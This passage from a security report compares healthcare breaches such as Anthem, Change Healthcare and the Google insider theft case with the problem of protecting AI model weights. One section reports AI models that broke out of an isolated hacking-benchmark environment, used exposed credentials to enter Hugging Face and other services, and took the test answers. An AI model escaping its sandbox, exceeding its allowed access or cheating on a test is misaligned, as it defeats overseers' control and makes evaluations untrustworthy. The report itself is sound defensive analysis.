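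We can't tell from these cases what a state would have done if the easy routes had been closed. A supporter of basics-first can answer that it would have had to use up something valuable, such as a zero-day (a software flaw the maker doesn't know about), which can cost millions of dollars to replace once a victim discovers it. RAND is less encouraging, because states build such tools for many operations and each extra use costs far less than the first. It also warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. For example, a perfect login system won't stop an engineer who takes a bribe.

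People also disagree about whether the size of model weights protects them. RAND assumes that files of several terabytes are easier to monitor and harder to copy unnoticed. A thief can sell a few patient records, but a small fraction of a model's weights is worth very little, so the thief has to move nearly all of the file. If size helps, weights are in this respect easier to defend than patient records, and the comparison with healthcare makes the developers' problem look worse than it is.

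Thiergart and colleagues rely on the size of the weights. They want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, so that the weights stay there even if every other defence fails. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to normal work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that size does not protect research know-how, which a person can pass on in a short conversation.

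The third disagreement is about whether legal requirements and public reporting would change what developers do. Healthcare organisations have been subject to both, and if the rules improved their security, similar rules might do the same for AI developers. In 2024, Ladish thought that companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that paid for it would fall behind rivals that didn't.

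That is an argument for making every developer pay, though a penalty that deters a hospital may do little to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. Most of the other proposals are voluntary. Rosen and Covino would make the NSA's help with detecting threats optional. Bearman, who saw no sign in May 2026 that the government would compel the companies to strengthen their security, asks them to commit to it jointly.

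The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted gave second-highest priority to sharing information about threats and incidents through trusted channels between AI developers, industry and government. Meserole also prefers to strengthen existing private channels. The OCR breach portal, by contrast, is open to anyone. Because there are so few frontier developers, a private channel could reach nearly everyone who has to defend weights. But customers and outside researchers would learn nothing from it, and no one could write the kind of study that Ignatovski and Jiang and colleagues wrote about hospitals.

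### How the views can be combined

A developer can follow both views because RAND's levels are cumulative. An SL5 system still needs MFA, software updates and a short list of people with access. RAND generally advises organisations to put one level firmly in place before spending heavily on the next, as the basics-first camp wants, because cost and effort rise steeply.

RAND makes an exception for developers that have to climb several levels within a few years, advising them to start on the slowest measures while they are still finishing the basics. Thiergart and colleagues devoted the first version of their standard to those measures, such as constructing secure buildings and ordering special hardware, because nobody can add them at short notice.

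Healthcare evidence can help with the lower security levels, where the main concerns are logins, access, insiders and vendors. It has little to offer on SL4 and SL5, since hospitals have no reason to build defences against an attacker with $1 billion. The two sides still disagree about how to spend limited time and staff. For example, a security chief with one engineer to spare this year must choose between having that person lock down employee accounts and having them help design a data centre that won't open until 2029.

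## How outside attackers got into healthcare networks

Investigators suspected a foreign government was behind the 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem, so it is a useful test of whether strong attackers use ordinary methods. Criminals seeking a ransom carried out the 2024 breach at the claims processor Change Healthcare. Both are among the three largest breaches on the OCR breach portal, and official documents describe them in enough detail to follow the attackers from entry to discovery.

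### Anthem, 2014 to 2015

Three groups of officials investigated the Anthem breach. Seven state insurance departments led an examination of the company's security and published the findings with their *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* (2016). HHS listed five possible HIPAA violations in its *Resolution Agreement* (2018). The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2019) sets out the attack date by date and charges Fujie Wang, a Chinese national, and a second person whose real name prosecutors did not know. The charges are allegations, and both defendants are presumed innocent.

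| Date | What the attackers did, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|
| February 18, 2014 | Sent phishing emails to employees of an Anthem subsidiary, and got malware running on at least one computer |
| May 13 | Entered Anthem's own network and ran code on a computer in Indiana |
| October and November | Explored the data warehouse, a central database holding personal data on Anthem's customers |
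| October 29 | Put a password-stealing tool on an Anthem computer and took out a file of stolen logins |
| December and January 2015 | Searched the warehouse for personal data, then compressed and encrypted the results |
| January 2015 | Moved the files to computers they controlled in the US, and from there to China |
| January 27 and 28 | Deleted some of the files from the file-sharing service they had used |
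| January 31 | Lost access when Anthem responded |

An employee of the subsidiary, Amerigroup, opened the email, and the malware installed a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control a computer remotely. From that computer the attackers spread to at least 90 systems and used at least 50 accounts, according to the insurance regulators' examiners.

HHS dates the Anthem theft from December 2, 2014 to January 27, 2015. Prosecutors say the attackers ran searches in December and January but moved data out of the warehouse only in January. The attackers moved the files with Citrix ShareFile, a commercial file-sharing service that Anthem had no relationship with. Anyone could open a free trial account there without verifying an email address.

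Anthem discovered the intrusion on January 27, 2015, though a settlement with the State of New Jersey gives the date as about January 29. The examiners' public report doesn't explain how Anthem detected the attackers. Anthem removed them within three days of discovering the intrusion.

The intruders' dwell time, from entry to discovery, was 343 days. By HHS's dates, they stole no customer records in the first 287 days. Prosecutors allege that the group sometimes waited months between steps. The delay gave Anthem more than nine months to detect them before any customer records were stolen.

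No single missing control explains the Anthem breach. The examiners concluded that Anthem's security before the breach was reasonable and at least as good as that of a typical company of its size and type. They also found weaknesses that the attacker exploited, but considered them common among comparable companies and kept the details confidential.

HHS was more critical of Anthem and identified five potential violations: an inadequate risk analysis, too little review of activity records, a failure to identify and respond to detections of the attack, weak access controls, and the unauthorised access itself. Anthem paid $16 million to settle without admitting any of them.

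The examiners and HHS could both be right, because the examiners compared Anthem with similar companies and HHS compared it with the law. If so, a typical large insurer in 2014 probably fell short of the law too. Matching the rest of the industry did not protect Anthem, and there is no obvious reason it would protect an AI developer.

The repairs give some idea of what was missing. Anthem put two-factor login on all its remote access tools, added a system to manage administrators' accounts, recorded more activity and improved its monitoring of critical databases. HHS required regular reviews of activity records and tighter control over access between systems. But after losing 78.8 million people's data, a company will fix every weakness it can find, including some that played no part in the breach.

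### Change Healthcare, 2024

In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group described to a House subcommittee the attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare. On February 12, 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a portal that gave staff remote access to their work desktops. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication. The criminals moved through Change's systems, copied data and set off ransomware nine days later, on February 21.

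The Nebraska Attorney General's Office, which is suing over the breach, alleges that someone posted a low-level customer support employee's username and password on February 11 in a Telegram group known for selling stolen logins. The hacker then allegedly created new administrator accounts, installed malware and took terabytes of data. The state also alleges that the missing MFA violated UnitedHealth's own policy.

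Witty could not say why the portal had been left out. Fierce Healthcare reported that he told Congress he was "as frustrated as anybody" about the oversight. It also reported that UnitedHealth had bought Change in late 2022 and was still upgrading Change's ageing systems.

Change first determined that the attackers had been in its systems from February 17 to 20, according to TechRepublic's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Affects Over 100 Million People*. Witty later testified that they had entered on February 12. February 17 to 20 may be when they copied the data, in which case they needed only about five days to find what they wanted.

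UnitedHealth learned of the intruders only when ransomware locked its systems. Because it didn't know how they had got in, it cut off Change's data centres entirely. That stopped the attack from spreading but also disrupted pharmacies and medical payments across the country. UnitedHealth paid the ransom, which TechRepublic put at $22 million in Bitcoin.

HHS's register lists 192.7 million people, which is the final total according to a company spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*.

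Witty also testified that UnitedHealth repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. Despite that record, attackers got in through one login page and stole data on more than half the country's population.

The nine-day dwell time is much shorter than Anthem's 343 days, but the attackers chose when to end it, because ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to get paid. Someone stealing data for a government or a rival company has no reason to announce the theft. Anthem's dwell time is therefore probably the better guide to how long a state could go unnoticed after copying a developer's model weights, though even that figure may be too low, since it comes from an intrusion that somebody eventually found.

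### Multi-factor authentication

A password is easy to copy, and anyone with a copy can use it from anywhere. MFA requires a second proof, such as a small hardware key or a code from a phone app. With a typical app, the phone and the company's server share a secret number, and each uses it with the current time to calculate a short code that changes about every 30 seconds. A thief who has only the password can't calculate the code.

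An attacker can still get around one-time codes by building a fake login page and passing any code an employee enters there to the real site before it expires. Hardware keys that follow modern standards prevent this. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device and uses it to sign a fresh message for each login. The signature also covers the website's address, so the real site rejects a signature made for a fake page.

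MFA would very likely have interrupted the Change attack at the first step, because the criminals had a working password but nothing in Witty's account suggests that they also had the employee's phone. They might still have found another way in.

At Anthem, MFA would not have stopped the first step, because the malware ran on the computer of an employee who had already logged in. It could have helped from October 29, when the attackers took the file of stolen logins. If Anthem had required a second proof of identity at the data warehouse, the attackers could not have opened it with those passwords alone. MFA on remote access tools, which Anthem added after the breach, might not have kept them out of the warehouse, because they were already working from computers inside the network.

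Even MFA at the warehouse might only have delayed the attackers, because an intruder who controls an analyst's computer can wait until the analyst logs in and then use the open connection.

RAND includes MFA in its lowest security level, so frontier developers presumably use it already. The Change breach is more useful to them as a warning about systems that MFA doesn't cover. UnitedHealth apparently had MFA almost everywhere, and the exception was in a business it had bought less than two years earlier. An AI developer that buys a startup also takes on its old login pages and forgotten accounts.

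### Limited privileges

Limiting privileges means giving each account only the access its owner needs to do their job. This is most important for administrators, whose accounts can change settings, read other people's files and create new users. Attackers who get into an ordinary account usually try to get into an administrator's account next.

Companies can make stolen administrator passwords less useful with privileged account management, which Anthem added after its breach. A central vault stores the passwords, issues them for a limited time, records who asked for them and changes them after use, so a password stolen from a computer may no longer work.

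Changing passwords after every use would have interrupted the Anthem attack between the first infected computer and the data warehouse. According to prosecutors, the attackers stole logins on October 29 and entered the warehouse on November 12, by which time the stolen passwords would have stopped working. But prosecutors don't say the attackers used those logins to enter the warehouse, and attackers whose password-stealing tool was still in place could have collected new ones.

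A customer support employee at Change should not have been able to create administrator accounts. If Nebraska's version of events is right, the attacker must have found another weakness that made this possible, but it isn't identified in the public documents. Requiring a second person to approve every new administrator account might have stopped the attacker at that point, or at least alerted someone before the copying began.

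AI developers should be able to restrict access more tightly than Anthem could. An insurer's analysts need to look at customer data to do their work, but few of a developer's staff need to read the weights, so limiting access should disrupt a developer's work less. This is an inference from how the two kinds of data are used.

### Network separation

Network separation, or segmentation, divides a network into zones and lets only approved traffic pass between them, so a computer in the billing office can't connect to the research database unless a rule allows it. In a flat network, which has no such zones, an infected computer can try to connect to any other computer.

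The Anthem attackers crossed at least two boundaries where separation could have stopped them. They got into a computer at Amerigroup, a subsidiary, in February and into Anthem's own network in May, and they reached the warehouse in the autumn. A strict barrier between Amerigroup and Anthem might have confined the attack to the subsidiary. A barrier around the warehouse could have allowed connections only from a few approved computers, so the attackers would have had to find and take over one of those. HHS's corrective plan listed segmentation between systems as one way for Anthem to fix its access controls.

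Some separation between Change and its parent company, UnitedHealth, seems to have held. Witty testified that there was no evidence the attack had spread to UnitedHealth or its other businesses, and credited the company's decision to cut Change's connections. The criminals had been inside for nine days before that, so something else may have kept them out of UnitedHealth earlier. The unfinished merger of the two companies' systems could be part of the reason, although Witty didn't suggest it.

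Containing the attack within Change Healthcare did little to protect patients, because the company held data on 192.7 million people. Separation reduces a loss only when an organisation spreads its valuable data over several zones. A developer can't usefully do that with a model's weights, since the model needs all of them to run. The developer has to rely on a strong barrier around the one zone that holds them, and that barrier must still let users' requests in and the model's answers out.

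### Monitoring for bulk queries

Databases can record every query, including who sent it, when, and how many records came back. Monitoring software builds a profile of each account's normal activity and raises an alarm when the account departs from it. An analyst who usually looks up a few thousand customers and then requests several million at night should trigger an alarm.

At Anthem, this control would have taken effect in December, after every earlier defence had failed. HHS puts the theft at 56 days, during which the attackers took records on 78.8 million people, an average of 1.4 million a day. An alarm in the first week could have prevented most of the loss.

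A data warehouse exists to answer large queries. Anthem's own analysts probably ran some that covered millions of customers, so an alarm based only on query size would have gone off constantly. A useful alarm would also need to consider other signs, such as a query from an unfamiliar computer, or results that someone immediately encrypts and sends to an outside service.

Someone also has to respond to security alerts. One potential violation HHS listed was a failure by Anthem to identify and respond to "detections" of the incident, which suggests Anthem's systems may have detected signs of the attack before January 27. HHS did not publish what those signs were.

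Monitoring for bulk copying could be easier for weights than for patient records. Normally, only the servers that run or train the model read a complete set of weights, so a developer can list those servers and treat any other reader as suspicious. But an attacker who controls one of the listed servers would look normal, and new servers load the weights every time a developer adds capacity.

### Whether Anthem shows a state using ordinary methods

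Prosecutors describe ordinary methods. The group sent deceptive emails, stole passwords, explored the network and took the data out through a commercial file-sharing service. The indictment mentions no zero-day, although prosecutors do not have to disclose everything they know.

Prosecutors still called the techniques "extremely sophisticated", with some reason. The group tailored its emails to the recipients, encrypted the data it took, deleted files to hide its activity and waited for months. But most of this takes patience and care, which criminals attacking a hospital could also show if they had the time. Victims also benefit from describing their attackers as exceptional, because it makes the breach look harder to prevent.

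The attacker's link to a government is less certain than its methods. CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the regulators' examination, identified the attacker with high confidence but had only medium confidence that it was acting for a foreign government. CrowdStrike's definition of medium confidence can mean that information is credible but not reliable enough for a firmer judgement, or that people interpret it differently.

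Others have stated the link more strongly. In a press release published by YubaNet (2017), California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, spoke of a "significant degree of confidence". By 2020 Anthem was calling its attackers "state-sponsored", according to *Anthem to Pay $39.5M to Settle 2015 Cyber-Attack* (Commins, 2020). Neither cited new evidence for the stronger wording.

The regulators never named the government. According to *Officials*, in Becker's Hospital Review, US law enforcement asked Jones not to name it because the investigation was continuing. The indictment places the hacking group in China but does not allege that the Chinese government directed it. It charges the defendants with fraud and computer crimes, not with spying.

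The motive is also unknown, and Jones said the investigators had no information about it. CrowdStrike said that earlier attacks linked to the same government had not led to personal data reaching anyone outside a government. That pattern fits espionage better than identity theft, but it comes from other attacks.

The public record supports the limited conclusion that a patient, well-organised foreign group, possibly working for a state, allegedly used methods available to ordinary criminals to get everything it wanted from a company with reasonable security. This favors the basics-first view, because a developer with weak basic security would be open to the same kind of attack.

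Like Operation Aurora and the theft of the F-35 plans, the case can't show what the attackers would have done at a better-defended company.

Prosecutors allege that the same group broke into three other large US businesses, in technology, basic materials and communications, over the same period. They say it stole confidential business information from the basic materials company through the same file-sharing service. If so, the group wanted more than personal records and its methods also worked on trade secrets, which brings the case closer to AI.

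### Intrusions at AI organisations

There is much less public evidence about AI organisations. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not make the breach public.

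The hacker didn't get any weights, but did get some of the research know-how, which is harder to protect. Limiting access to the weights doesn't protect methods that staff discuss on a forum many colleagues can read.

The best documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. It concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but did not know whose system it was.

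Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a benchmark of hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the restricted test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they took the answers to the test. OpenAI found no purpose for the intrusion beyond cheating on the benchmark.

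OpenAI found that the models had entered four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, using publicly exposed credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, a technology company, said the agent had also accessed its systems.

Both companies noticed the activity themselves. Hugging Face uses AI to search its security records for signs of trouble, and several signs together revealed the attack. OpenAI's security team spotted unusual activity on its side. Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

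Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the campaign lasted about four and a half days and involved some 17,600 recorded actions. Attackers were inside Change's network for twice as long, and inside Anthem's for about 76 times as long. Hugging Face evidently detected the intruder quickly, but the models also worked quickly and reached their target before anyone stopped them. Anthem had 287 days to notice its attackers before the theft began, whereas an AI attack could start and finish between an organisation's weekly checks of its activity records.

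Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and advises other organisations to have one ready.

The case is also a warning about network separation. The test environment had no direct internet access, and OpenAI considered it highly isolated. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials and unknown flaws to attack Hugging Face. An attacker that uses both doesn't fit neatly into either the basics-first or the state-threat view.

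The credential theft at Change Healthcare is also a limited guide for AI developers. MFA protects logins by people, who can take out a phone or touch a hardware key, but many of the credentials in an AI company's systems belong to programs, which log in to each other automatically thousands of times a day and can't do either. Developers can protect these credentials by making them expire within hours and limiting each one to a single task, but the healthcare cases offer little evidence on how well that works.

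## Employees and other insiders

The intruders at Anthem and Change Healthcare had to get someone else's login. Employees already have their own, so multi-factor authentication does not stop an employee who wants to steal.

Most insiders who cause breaches don't want to steal anything. A clerk might post a letter to the wrong patient, or a nurse might look up a neighbour's test results. Others do steal, such as a billing assistant who sells patients' details to an identity thief. An organisation could report any of these to the OCR breach portal as unauthorised access or disclosure, but they need different remedies, because training that helps the clerk won't deter the billing assistant.

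### How many breaches begin inside

In Ignatovski's data, unauthorised access or disclosure accounts for 1,483 of the 6,612 large breaches up to December 2025, or 22.4%. This only approximates the share that insiders cause. Lost devices (3.2%) and careless disposal of records (1.7%) are usually staff mistakes too, and adding them brings the total to about 27%. Employees' thefts of laptops or paper files are counted as theft, along with burglaries.

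In *Evaluation of Causes of Protected Health Information Breaches* (2019), Jiang and Bai examined 1,138 large breaches from October 2009 to December 2017 and found that 53% began inside the organisation. A 2020 review, *Hospital Bring-Your-Own-Device Security Challenges and Solutions*, described healthcare as the only industry in which insider error and misuse were more common than outside threats such as hacking.

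Both findings are out of date. In Ignatovski's yearly counts, hacking caused 19% of large breaches through 2017 and 73% of those from 2018 to 2025. Even if insiders had caused every breach that wasn't a hack, they would account for only 27% of the recent ones. Many hacks start with a staff mistake, such as opening a phishing email, but an outsider then takes the data.

Insiders still cause most healthcare breaches if small ones are included, since nearly all small breaches are unauthorised access or disclosure. Each of these exposes few records. For a developer protecting model weights, the number of insider incidents matters less than whether any one of them could produce a complete copy of the weights.

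### Mistakes and curiosity

Official reports miss a lot of everyday carelessness. In a 2016 study, *Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice*, observers recorded 520 breaches of confidentiality in hospitals. Of these, 54.6% involved staff looking up patient information or passing it on, mostly to colleagues who weren't treating the patient or to people outside the hospital. About half of the people involved were physicians, so medical training evidently doesn't prevent such breaches.

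In *Exploring the Role of Nursing Ethics in Shaping Information Security Culture*, a nurse says people open records they don't need out of curiosity, and that they might also want to sell the information to journalists.

Employees snooping out of curiosity should be a much smaller problem for model weights than for medical records, because people can't learn anything interesting by reading billions of numbers. Curiosity could matter more for a developer's unreleased plans or its customers' conversations, which people would enjoy reading.

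Mistakes are a more serious worry for AI developers. Anthropic accidentally published the source code of one of its products, and RAND says that much insider risk comes from people who mean no harm. It cites a survey in which 57% of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes and 62% shared them by text or email. It also cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, contain an unprotected password or key. An accident is unlikely to leak several terabytes of weights, but it could easily expose the password that protects them.

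### Three OCR settlements

OCR's settlements name the controls it thinks were missing, though organisations usually settle without admitting a violation.

Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State paid $240,000 in June 2023 to settle a case of security guards reading patient records out of curiosity. The hospital had reported that 23 guards in its emergency department used their own logins to read the records of 429 people without a work reason. It had failed to limit the guards' access to what their work required, which might include a patient's room number but not a doctor's notes.

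Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million in February 2017 over a breach that exposed the records of 80,000 people. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012. The hospital system had failed to remove old access rights and to review its activity logs regularly, even though it had identified the problem in its own risk analyses for years.

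Insider breaches through accounts left open after staff leave are about the easiest to catch. An organisation only has to compare its active accounts with a list of current staff and close any account without an owner. The list has to include the staff of affiliated offices, who won't appear on the organisation's own payroll.

Montefiore Medical Center in New York paid $4.75 million in February 2024 because an employee had stolen the records of 12,517 patients in 2013 and sold them to an identity theft ring. Montefiore learned of the theft in May 2015, when police told the hospital they had evidence that someone had stolen a patient's information. Among other things, OCR faulted the hospital for not monitoring activity in its record systems.

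Access reviews are harder in a case like Montefiore's, because the employee had a valid account and looked up records as part of the job. A reviewer has to look for unusual activity, such as an employee opening far more files than colleagues in the same role, or files on patients with no appointment. A review might not have caught this employee, but without one the hospital had to rely on the police.

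### Thefts at AI and technology companies

The best court record of insider theft at an AI company concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on the systems that run Google's AI data centres. The dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account | Logged the activity but did not notice the theft |
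| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup | Did not know |
| By May 30, 2023 | Founded his own AI company in Shanghai | Did not know |
| December 2, 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second account while in China | Detected the uploads |
| December 8 | Told an investigator the files were evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them | Did not yet know of the earlier uploads |
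| December 26 | Resigned | |
| December 29 | | Learned he had pitched his company to investors, cut off his access, searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads |

Ding stole trade secrets about Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a network card. He did not take model weights.

Google already had most of the controls that the three hospitals lacked. It limited the files to employees whose work related to them, required two-factor login and logged file transfers. The access limits did not stop Ding because he needed the files for his job. He also avoided immediate detection by copying text from the files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those. Google's software was probably less likely to flag the copies than the originals.

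Google took 587 days from Ding's first upload to discover what he had done, longer than the 343 days the Anthem attackers went unnoticed. Investigators found the uploads when they searched his history, and a search on December 8 would presumably have found them three weeks earlier. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, after he had signed the statement.

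The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is discouraging for Google, since a careful thief might have gone unnoticed for longer. Ding's lawyer argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported.

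In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to Chinese officials, only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

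On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). A sentence this short may not deter someone who expects to build a company on what they steal.

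Prosecutors describe a similar delay at Apple. A Department of Justice indictment alleges that an engineer named Wang accepted a job with the US arm of a Chinese self-driving car company in November 2017, more than four months before he resigned. Apple reviewed the logs for the confidential databases of its own self-driving project in about May 2018, after he had left. Both companies, like Memorial, kept logs but examined the important ones too late. Neither prosecution alleges theft of a frontier model's weights.

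### Why developers can restrict weights more than hospitals can restrict records

A hospital can't limit each doctor to a fixed list of patients, because nobody knows who will be on duty when an unconscious patient arrives, and a doctor who has to wait for permission may miss an allergy. HIPAA exempts doctors who need a record for treatment from its rule that staff should see only the minimum necessary information, and it requires hospitals to have a way to reach electronic records in an emergency.

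Many hospitals let clinicians override a lock on a patient's record, which staff call "breaking the glass", if they give a reason. The hospital then checks afterwards whether the reason was good. This gives very little protection if nobody checks.

Few of a developer's staff need to read model weights directly, and an emergency that requires someone to do so within five minutes seems unlikely. A developer can therefore require approval before staff access the weights, whereas a hospital often has to grant access first and review it afterward. This reasoning doesn't apply to documents like the ones Ding copied, which many engineers need every day.

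AI developers can overlook emergency access to their systems. Experts told RAND that even with several layers of defence, a few people in operations or legal departments may have "break glass" access, such as a full set of encryption keys. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses the other defences, and some of the people who have it know little about technology.

### Letting people use weights without copying them

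RAND's SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, lets the public query a model but limits how many people can have each riskier kind of access.

| Kind of access | What the person can do | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Capped output | Run any code on the weights, but take out only a little data | 100 people |
| Isolated room | Work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connection | 50 people |
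| Copying | Make a new full copy | 20 people |

The safest way to let researchers work on a model is to give them only functions that the security team has checked. For example, a researcher who wants to train a model further can send data to a server, get back the model's results, and then send corrections. The server adjusts the weights, and the researcher never sees them.

These functions need careful checking, because some that look harmless can leak the weights. For example, a researcher could copy the whole model by repeatedly running a function that returns one weight at a time. RAND also warns against letting researchers choose their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, because a carefully chosen one can make the score reveal the weights.

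Capping output gives researchers more freedom, because they can run whatever code they like within a quota. RAND suggests a quota of about one gigabyte of results a month for each researcher. At that rate, one thief would need 83 years to take out a one-terabyte model, and fifty working together would need 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief could make do with a tenth of the data or less, because compressed or partial copies of a model can still be useful. At a tenth, one thief would need about eight years and fifty would need two months. The cap therefore protects well against one dishonest researcher but poorly against a large group, which is a good reason to keep the number of accounts small.

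An isolated room relies on guards to keep out phones and storage devices, since people cannot memorise terabytes of weights. RAND considers such rooms promising for work that needs the most freedom, but more expensive and harder to scale up.

### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, a system carries out a sensitive action only after another authorised person confirms it with their own login. RAND would require this for changes to sensitive code, such as the software that guards the weights. It would require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each new full copy of a model. The software has to enforce the rule, because otherwise engineers in a hurry will use a "force" option or edit the files directly.

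If one in 1,000 people with access were willing to steal, two people picked at random would both be willing only about one time in a million. Requiring a second person's approval gives less protection than that, because thieves can choose whom to ask and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

While Ding was in China in December 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the door of his Google office on three days, making it look as though he was at work. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this. Someone willing to do that might also approve a friend's request. Developers can reduce the risk by having software pick the approver and by checking a sample of approvals later.

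The healthcare cases provide no evidence on whether requiring a second person to approve access works, because hospitals can't do this each time a doctor opens a chart. Developers who adopted this control would be relying on expert judgement.

### Vetting staff

For SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Contractors' staff with the same access would need the same checks.

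Repeated screening is probably more useful than a check at hiring. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began uploading files three years later, around the time a startup was recruiting him, so a check in 2019 would probably have found nothing. By November 2023 he was presenting himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company, which a later check could have found.

Colleagues can also help spot insider theft. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In the remaining cases, apparently nobody had, so a developer can't rely on colleagues alone.

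Vetting is weakest against foreign intelligence services. RAND describes states that train people for sensitive jobs before they apply, and recruiters who hide whom they work for. An employee recruited this way might believe they are doing paid consulting for a startup, so they would have nothing to confess in an interview.

### What these controls cost

The clearest drawback of SL3 is the burden on research. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), give researchers full access to the weights. A developer that follows SL3 would have to rebuild those tools or move the work into an isolated room. Some of that burden would fall on safety research, because interpretability researchers are often trying to make models safer.

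Experts disagreed on how far to restrict access. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces remove much of the conflict between limiting access and getting work done, because people who can work through a safe tool don't need a copy of the weights. That seems right for routine work but less so for new research, where nobody knows in advance which tools they will need.

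Reviewing logs hardly slows research, and it was the control most noticeably missing in the Memorial, Montefiore and Google cases. A developer that wants to start with the least burdensome measure could search an employee's file transfers from the past year whenever that employee resigns or breaks a data rule.

Monitoring does damage trust, because thieves are rare and most of the people it flags will be honest. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is a thief, and that a system flags nine thieves out of ten but also 2% of honest staff. It would flag about 20 honest people for every thief. An employer that treats them all as suspects will lose good staff, and the rest may stop reporting their own mistakes, which are the most common problem.

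Screening people by nationality would burden many honest researchers and still miss people like Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who spied for Moscow and said he did it for money. Some developers may be tempted to screen this way because Ding is Chinese and the companies in both prosecutions have ties to China.

Insider controls can also hinder whistleblowers, and this harm is the hardest to avoid because a whistleblower may need to copy documents that the company wants to keep secret. RAND warns that a spy can pose as someone who shares an employee's ideals, for instance by telling a person who wants slower AI progress that a leak would help. This risk gives security teams a reason to watch employees with strong views about safety, who may also be the most likely to report a real danger.

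HIPAA lets an employee who believes in good faith that a hospital is breaking the law or endangering patients give records to a health oversight agency or to the employee's own lawyer. The federal trade-secret law used against Ding also protects people who confidentially give a secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, not conduct that is dangerous but legal. A California law passed in 2025 adds some protection for certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

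Restricting access to weights should do little harm to whistleblowers, who can use test results and internal messages to show that a model is dangerous. Closely monitoring those messages would harm whistleblowers much more. RAND's SL3 includes a way for staff to report security risks to company leaders, but that is little use to someone whose complaint is about the leaders.

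## Vendors, contractors and partners that hold copies

An organisation can screen its own employees, read their logs and close their accounts the day they leave. It has much less control over a vendor's employees, who work on the vendor's computers under the vendor's rules. Hospitals have dealt with this problem for years because they send patient records to billing firms, cloud hosts, debt collectors and data analysts. AI developers also share with outsiders, exchanging training data with the firms that produce it, giving testers and customers access to models, and sometimes handing over the weights themselves.

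### Vendors in the breach reports

Ignatovski found that business associates, the vendors that handle patient data under HIPAA, were involved in 22.1% of the large breaches reported from 2009 to 2013, 20.9% from 2014 to 2019, and 36.6% from 2020 to 2025. Ignatovski also reports an 8% yearly rise in the odds that a breach involves a vendor, but the yearly figures look more like a single jump, from 23.3% in 2019 to 39.8% in 2020. The share has stayed above 32% since.

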